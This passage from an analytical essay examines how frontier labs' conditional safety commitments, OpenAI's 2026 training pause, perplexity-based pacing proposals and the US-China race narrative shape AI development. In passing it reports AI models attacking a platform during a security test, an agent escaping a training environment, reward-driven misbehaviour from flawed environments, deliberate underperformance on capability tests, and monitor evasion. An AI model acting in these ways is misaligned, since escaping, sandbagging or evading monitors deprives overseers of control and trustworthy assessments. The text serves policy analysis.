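The prediction is about a different situation, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one rival is careless or won't show its safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing and has no firm duty to wait.

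Companies sometimes loosen safety promises for reasons unrelated to competitors' safeguards. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its stricter security standard had to withstand, saying that the risks in question did not require protection against them. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a model for the first time. The approaching launch may explain the change better than any belief about rivals.

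### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause immediately.

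OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026. In its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements such as the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI says it will keep using the older framework as well. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell if it ever uses the clause.

Google DeepMind added a similar condition to its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. It wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them, and that its adoption of the framework's rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

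OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's 2024 footnote both depend on the idea that a second dangerous system adds little to the danger of the first. That is plausible for misuse, because someone who can already get help with a weapon from one company's model gains little from another's. It is much less plausible for loss of control, because every badly guarded system is another chance for something to go wrong. If each system had an independent 10 percent chance of escaping, adding a second would raise the chance of at least one escape from 10 to 19 percent.

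### A company that paused while it was behind

Events in the summer of 2026 went against the prediction. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. The same day, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

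刘 (2026) describes the pause in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold. A new monitoring system was supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

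OpenAI was behind at the time, at least commercially. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. OpenAI's decision to stop at that point suggests that it does not loosen its limits whenever a rival pulls ahead.

The pause is only limited evidence of OpenAI's restraint. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Some commenters suspected that "paused for safety" might become a respectable label for a training run that was going badly, and 刘 notes that outsiders can hardly tell the difference. The pause also followed an embarrassing accident, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a rival released something dangerous. Still, holding back the largest run for safety reasons goes further than OpenAI's competitor clause would suggest.

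### The proposal for shared limits

By its own account, OpenAI stopped both training and testing its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a training environment, and it did so "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now cites this disadvantage in arguing for rules that bind everyone.

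In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman say they want labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

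The essay partly abandons the safe-or-unsafe framing. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the two wrote that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If so, building AI carefully is not enough, and people also have to decide how far to develop it.

*People must remain in control of the future* did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle but fair on the draft, because nobody can hold a lab to a limit that has no number.

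### Perplexity as a speed limit

In September, Amodei called for the labs to slow down together. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that this left open how anyone would measure the pace. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

To calculate it, researchers give a model text it has not seen in training. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that really came next, then

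loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI reports the loss, also called log-perplexity, on a collection of its own source code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

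*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most training methods merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of text. If so, progress in prediction is the thing to watch. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone. Publishing OpenAI's scores showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

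A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power, which is that it would also catch models that get better at prediction by using computing power more efficiently. A researcher quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains.

### Why Anthropic objected

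Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives his figures.

Loss measures how well a model learns to predict text in pretraining, but not what it gains afterwards from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

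Don't Worry About the Vase observes that, in OpenAI's own data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, though they are almost three years apart. If the labs had agreed in 2023 not to train models to a loss more than slightly below GPT-4's, OpenAI could still have made nearly all the progress it made up to late 2025. Its scores have improved sharply since then, so a limit would restrict it more now than in 2023.

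Kaplan's next objection is that the measure is easy to game. A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to any token with a Z in it, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice that, but a subtler trick might affect one token in a hundred. If the model gave each of those tokens a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, its loss would rise by about 1, which is as much as GPT-3.5's whole score.

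Kaplan also objects that if a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. In this method, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks in artificial environments, and a badly designed environment can reward the wrong behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

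Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add measures of how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would close the gap, though a company could also game capability tests, for example by training a model to do badly on them.

Kaplan works for a competitor, but his main complaint isn't merely self-serving, because Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own idea. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project agree with much of the criticism but still favour a limit. They suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They also worry about an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better methods that they aren't allowed to use, and AI then improves very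 quickly if the agreement collapses or someone steals the methods. But a delay can be worthwhile even if some of the lost progress comes back later, and people can add to a standard once it exists.

Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging whether companies comply. Models of the race suggest why this matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms stop in time if each sees immediately when the other stops. Rivals can look at a published loss curve, but the company that publishes it also controls the training, the data and the choice of model. Until an outsider can check the reported loss, a rival that doubts it has little reason to slow down. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that getting all the leading developers to agree on a method will be hard.

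### Competition or conviction

Companies may have loosened their safety promises for either of two reasons, and the clauses don't all support the same one. They may believe in their limits but drop them when competition makes them hard to keep. Or they may continue because they believe that if a careful company stops, careless ones will shape the future.

| Clause | Date | Reading it fits better |
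|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | April 2025 | Competition |
| Google DeepMind's adoption of its own rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | February 2025 | Competition |
| Anthropic can't follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, because the least careful developers would set the pace | February 2026 | Conviction |
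| Anthropic will delay while it has a significant lead | February 2026 | Either |
| Anthropic will delay to match its rivals if all of them are demonstrably careful | February 2026 | Conviction |

In its clause, OpenAI claims only that following a careless rival would do little extra harm, not that the world would be safer with OpenAI in front. A company might write this if it wanted to keep selling and needed to know that doing so was tolerable. DeepMind's condition also doesn't depend on believing that DeepMind is the better builder. Anthropic does argue that the world would be safer with it in front, and its promise to wait if every rival is careful is what one would expect from a company that really believes this. The promise is also easy to make, since its condition may never hold.

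Anthropic's wording can't settle why it dropped its promise to pause alone, because a company under commercial pressure would naturally choose the most flattering reason for doing what it already wanted to do. Its conduct in a year when it was winning would be better evidence. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was well ahead of OpenAI in revenue and had not restored the promise, which counts against the view that competition loosens only the limits of companies that are losing. But its appendix requires a technical lead rather than a commercial one, and a company with the most customers may also have the most to lose from pausing.

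Neither competition nor the belief that careful developers must stay in front explains OpenAI's pause well, since both were reasons to keep going. The simplest explanation is that a danger inside one's own company is harder to ignore than one that depends on what rivals might do.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies that feel forced to race should be asking governments to stop it. Whether they ask is a good test of conviction. If Anthropic can't pause because others would carry on, a rule that stopped everyone would remove its reason for continuing, and a company that cared only about catastrophe should badly want such a rule. The 2024 footnote at least tied lower safeguards to a campaign for regulation. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. According to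 Constantin, Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. These are requests for rules under which the companies could keep building, as one would expect from people who fear the race but also want its result.

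## How the framing becomes a contest between states

To justify building first, a company has to believe it is more careful than its rivals. Americans who want to beat China to AGI usually argue instead that a democracy should own the technology rather than a dictatorship. That would be a reason to hurry even if every superintelligence obeyed its owner perfectly. So once the argument moves from companies to states, people can stop asking whether the superintelligence will be safe.

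### From "whoever builds it" to "our country"

Three beliefs turn AI into a contest that a nation has to win: that AGI is only a few years away ("short timelines"), that AI will then advance suddenly from human ability to far beyond it ("fast take-off"), and that the country that gets there first will gain a decisive strategic advantage over all others. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, all three became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT.

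The argument depends on all three assumptions. If AGI were thirty years off, a government could wait and see. If AI improved gradually, a country that fell behind could catch up. If the leader couldn't dominate other countries, coming second would be bearable.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain in *The Manhattan Trap* that when the rivals have nuclear weapons, the third belief requires a jump in military power so sudden that they cannot build their own systems or interfere in time. The jump must also remove their ability to retaliate with those weapons. *Against racing to AGI* identifies two further assumptions, that a nation's security depends on who gets the advantage, and that some other country is racing or soon will. The safe-or-unsafe framing often includes the idea that the first system determines the outcome, but these two assumptions come from geopolitics.

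Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these arguments in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. He wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. He also argued that safety was a reason to race, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and by 2026 it reportedly managed over $1.5 billion. That gives him a financial interest in the build-out, though someone who sincerely believed the essay would probably have made the same investments.

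Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND, a group of democracies would scale up AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. They would gain "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of the economic benefits in return for moving towards democracy. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, which readers in Beijing and Moscow could reasonably take as a threat.

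### The race in American policy

American officials were worried about Chinese AI well before most of them had heard of AGI. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles noticed immediately. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a 2018 defence bill, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners wrote that "we must win the AI competition", as quoted by The Washington Times (2021).

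NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commission wanted much more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Its reasons, set out in the *Final Report Executive Summary*, were security, prosperity and the future of democracy, all of which an official could accept without having any opinion about superintelligence.

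In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machinery for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the policy partly to beliefs about AGI. It says that in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about misuse of AI turned into a worry that China would reach AGI first, and that American policy therefore came to combine helping American companies with slowing China down. Transformer, citing a report in Wired, names Jason Matheny as one of several people behind the controls. He had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

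This is the best evidence that the people most worried about superintelligence influenced the contest between states, but it is fairly weak because it consists of later accounts by critics and facts about people's careers. A government might also want to keep advanced chips from a rival army even if it weren't worried about superintelligence.

In public, Biden's officials talked about competition and risk together. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan, the national security adviser, presented the country's first strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI". He spoke of competing vigorously and also of problems that no country could solve alone. In private, officials stressed competition more. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials had come back to China. *The three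 main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their summary that officials calculated every move to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first item in the record to make AGI itself the goal of a national programme. A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the idea was gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Most of Washington still wanted a general technological lead, which doesn't require a crash programme.

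Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the model proved Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

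In an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the Department of War to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. He also said in a speech that "speed wins; speed dominates", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

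The memorandum is about getting soldiers and clerks to use AI that companies have already built. It never mentions AGI, and Hegseth doesn't explain what he means by alignment, so his sentence about alignment is probably not a decision to gamble with human extinction. The administration later asked for more care. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a presidential memorandum under which military AI must be reliable, robust, controllable and "steerable to the commander's intent". This is alignment with whoever gives the orders, which an army would want even without an AI race.

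### Who promoted the story, and what they wanted

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and three co-authors, traces how technology companies have used the race-with-China narrative. It follows the narrative through newspaper advertisements, company submissions and congressional testimony, and notes which policy each speaker was asking for. One of the paper's four authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws heavily on it.

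| Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | Restrictions would make America fall behind Chinese competitors | Room to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI | A bigger military AI budget |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
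| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |
| A campaign funded by Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Safety testing would let China take the lead | Defeat of California's safety bill, SB 1047 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Chinese AI would be autocratic | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, freer use of copyrighted material |

Several of them benefited from it. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir, which made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman was already using the story in 2017, when he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

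As the table shows, Anthropic and Nvidia use the same contest to argue for opposite policies on selling chips to China. Because the framing can justify either policy, it gives a government no basis for choosing between them. It mainly makes whatever a company already wanted sound patriotic. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

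A record of who said what shows that companies had a motive and an audience. It can't show that officials would have chosen differently without the companies, and many officials had their own reasons to fear China. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research groups that the article names as influences on Biden's policy.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, concentrates on the campaign against regulation. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Rather than dispute whether there is a race, Abiri asks whether deregulation would help anyone win it. It would do so only if three things were true:

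- *The lead lasts.* Abiri answers that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months.
- *Rules slow companies down a lot.* Much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation, and one review of it found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small.
- *Greater speed makes the country safer overall.* Abiri thinks it does the reverse, by making disinformation and biological weapons easier to produce and, later, by pushing states to deploy AGI they can't control.

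The first answer is strong against anyone who wants a general technological lead. If a rival can copy an advance within months, the advance isn't worth dropping safety rules for. Lawfare also argues that knowledge leaks, and adds that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. But Aschenbrenner expects AI to improve itself so quickly near the end of the race that a lead of a few months would be enough. The disagreement is about take-off speed, and measuring how fast rivals catch up today can't settle it. For the same reason, even a small delay from regulation would matter a great deal to Aschenbrenner.

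Abiri's main example is a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, and Lawfare quotes advertisements with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". Talk of a race evidently helped the ban pass the House, but it did not become law, so Sacks's remark about attaching the word China to anything is a bit too strong.

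### Whether China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh objects to the narrative on factual grounds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as writing that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he thinks the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. In 2025, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that American companies were racing one another to AGI and pointing to China to justify it. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that the leadership had not made AGI a national target.

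Chinese planning documents mostly support them. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its aim is to spread AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but does not commit the country to a particular one. The state's chief economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Even the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", and sounds less like a finish line.

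Funding and computing power also suggest that China is not running a state project to build AGI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as such a project would probably require. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, raised about $2 billion in funding rounds and its stock-market launch, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Those who argue that China is racing to build AGI point to the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, who have said they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a trillion-yuan investment announced by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. That warning suggests the government considers their work sensitive. A secret programme would also leave few traces in planning documents, as the Manhattan Project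 did.

The spending figures alone don't show whether Chinese developers are unwilling to race or unable to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. American export controls are one cause of the chip shortage.

The documents are also more consistent with Aschenbrenner's version of the narrative than with others. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously, not that it already did. Evidence that China was relaxed about AGI in 2025 counts heavily against officials' claims that a race was already on, but much less against his prediction of a late sprint. That evidence does mean there was time to try for an agreement before such a sprint began.

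### How the story could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh's most serious charge is that the story of a race can be self-fulfilling. American leaders announce that whoever gets AGI first will dominate the world, and that they intend to be first. Chinese leaders who had thought of AI as something like electricity now have to consider that it may be used against them. They start a crash programme as a precaution, and the Americans cite it as proof that they were right.

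*Against racing to AGI* adds that this can happen even if both sides would be better off holding back, because each may wrongly conclude that the other will never agree to do so. It also gives reasons for thinking a full race had not begun by 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many leading models for anyone to download.

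There is some evidence of the early steps. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the American AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, and a Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Biden's chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. A review of the literature on an "AI cold war" by He and Heeks found the same worry that militarisation leads to more militarisation.

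None of this amounts to a Chinese race to AGI. A country that makes more of its own chips because it can't buy them is responding to the embargo, and would do so whatever Americans said about superintelligence. The remark in Shanghai is one person's complaint, though a believable one. If China begins a crash programme, both sides of the argument will say it confirms their view. To judge which side is right, one would need to know what reason Chinese leaders gave for the programme, and whether they decided on it before or after the American declarations.

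### The replies to racing

Katzke and Futerman grant nearly everything that advocates of a race believe. They assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. They argue that a race is extremely dangerous under these assumptions.

If superintelligence would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, then an American project to build it threatens China's survival, and China has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. America could avoid this in only three ways. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing either. America might keep the project secret, but that is hard when it needs so much energy and so many chips and people. Or China might think it was about to win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.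 China could also erase America's lead by stealing the technology, and preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

An American project that survived this would still have to control the system. A more powerful superintelligence would do more harm if it escaped, and control is hardest during the kind of sudden jump in ability that a decisive advantage requires. Even with perfect control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that America had over China. They could use it to stage a coup, which might end the American democracy that the race was meant to protect.

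Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", known in formal models as a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. The states therefore need a way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and be separate from the economy. This is the weakest part of their case, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build very powerful AI as a commercial product, and an inspector might find it hard to separate the chatbot business from the weapon.

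Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a race would lead to war, which is one of the three dangers they name. The other two are that the rival side wins and that both sides lose control of what they have built. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and that nuclear powers would hesitate to bomb each other over apparently harmless research. But the same disbelief would make governments careless about losing control.

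Rendall and colleagues also respond to Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety. The plan requires China to do nothing to stop America from pulling ahead, and America then to intimidate or disarm China without suffering unbearable losses. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to work on alignment, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. This last objection is enough to defeat the plan in practice.

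*Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning the race would bring dominance. AI may improve in many small steps, none of which lets its owner dominate a rival one step behind. If AI at level 30 can defeat AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29, the winner needs an enormous lead. Such a lead is hard to keep, partly because AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level can stop the best-resourced state attackers. A rival that falls behind can also turn to sabotage. An intelligence explosion might produce a large enough lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result.

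Originally, a state that races alone gets 4 and a state in mutual restraint gets 3, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The argument makes a small change, lowering the lone racer's pay-off to 3. That ties it with mutual restraint, so racing is no longer always better. The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on a judgement about the prize. Someone who thought a decisive advantage a little more likely would again conclude that racing is always better.

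In 2025 Schmidt and Wang, who had both done a lot to promote the race, joined the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in proposing an alternative. Under "mutually assured AI malfunction", each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. They said that a race in which several powers accept a high risk of losing control is like "global Russian roulette". *Against racing to AGI* finds the proposal worth studying but unstable, because better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without giant data centres, leaving less to sabotage, and because a government might fire missiles at a site it wrongly suspected of housing a secret project. The paper favours cooperation instead, from joint safety research to enforceable limits.

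### What can be said for racing

The critics have not shown that holding back is always wiser, and Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which it isn't. In their example, the US government thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will build, because the risk is 10 percent if it builds and 20 percent if it doesn't.

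The result depends on treating Chinese dominance as at least as bad as extinction. Suppose the 20 percent consists of a 5 percent chance of losing control and a 15 percent chance of Chinese dominance. Building is then better only if extinction is less than three times as bad as dominance. Most people who expect to have grandchildren would probably put the ratio higher, but a national security official might not.

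In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the side favouring acceleration made a more practical case. It argued that falling behind technologically is the gravest danger, that being first is the best deterrent, and that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. This is persuasive if no agreement is available. Treaties take years, and a country that slows down alone gets nothing in return if its rival carries on. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do if its opponent is certain to race no matter what, saying only that such certainty is unrealistic.

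Advocates are also right that export controls on chips slow the rival without requiring America to compromise on safety, so in principle the controls could allow more time for safety work. Whether they do depends on how America uses that time and how much the controls provoke the rival.

However, advocates often compare the wrong outcomes. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that a country can finish a race ahead of China and still be worse off than if there had been no race.

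### A race without AGI

Several of Trump's officials rejected the idea of an all-deciding superintelligence but kept talking about a race, which suggests that belief in such a system is not what makes the United States race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This is closer to a contest for market share. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares such a contest to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons.

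Their policy on chips did change. A government that expects the first AGI to decide everything will want to keep the best chips from its rival, but the administration went on to allow Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as a government that wants customers would. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that America has not consistently behaved like a country in a race to AGI. Hostility to regulation didn't depend on believing AGI was near, since it was at least as strong among officials who thought AGI was far away.

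A national race therefore does not require the safe-or-unsafe framing. Zuckerberg was warning senators about Chinese competitors in 2018, and the 2021 commission already wanted to win when most politicians had not yet thought about superintelligence. Rivalry with China, commercial interest and military habit were enough. During the Biden years, beliefs about AGI seem to have added the idea of a finish line and a reason to deny China the means of reaching it.

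The framing may still have had some influence. Trump's officials inherited language about races and dominance that believers in AGI had helped to spread, and nobody knows how much of it would have caught on without them. The officials also supported companies whose founders still believed in AGI. An official who thinks AGI is a distraction can still make it easier to build the data centres where OpenAI hopes to develop it.

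## What experiments and surveys show about the effect of framing

Researchers have randomly assigned legislators and members of the public to read different accounts of AI and compared their responses. Apparently nobody has yet done this with the people who build AI.

### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University worked with an AI think tank to email all of America's state legislators, about 7,300 people. Each legislator received one of six emails at random, with an invitation to a webinar (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the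 growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports an experiment in which legislators' offices received emails, with engagement measured by whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control emails, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. Legislators engaged equally with emails about competition and emails about ethics, regardless of party.

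This is weak evidence against the idea that talk of a race especially influences politicians. But clicks don't show how legislators would vote, and one who opens a story about China may come away wanting more regulation or less. Schiff and Schiff also ran the experiment a year before ChatGPT appeared, and neither of their themes was human extinction.

Later research on officials has mostly observed how they think about AI, without varying what they read. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, names three especially prominent framings of AI in American policy: economic, geopolitical and ethical. The safety of superintelligence is not one of the three. *How new issues become polarized* combines a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states with four case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It finds that compromise was common at first,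 partly because neither party clearly owned the issue, and that competing definitions of the problem are among the things that can make the issue partisan.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became famous. Between the two, Republican officials moved towards majority support for regulation. A product that people could try may have changed more minds than any framing did. But ChatGPT's release also prompted many warnings, and the surveys can't separate their effect from that of the product itself.

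### What headlines about extinction do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that stories about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Participants read five headlines, with the opening lines of each article, about either existential threats, immediate harms or benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

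The headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The increase was modest, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 points in June. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the May experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. In the larger June experiment, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no effect. People in every group in June also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

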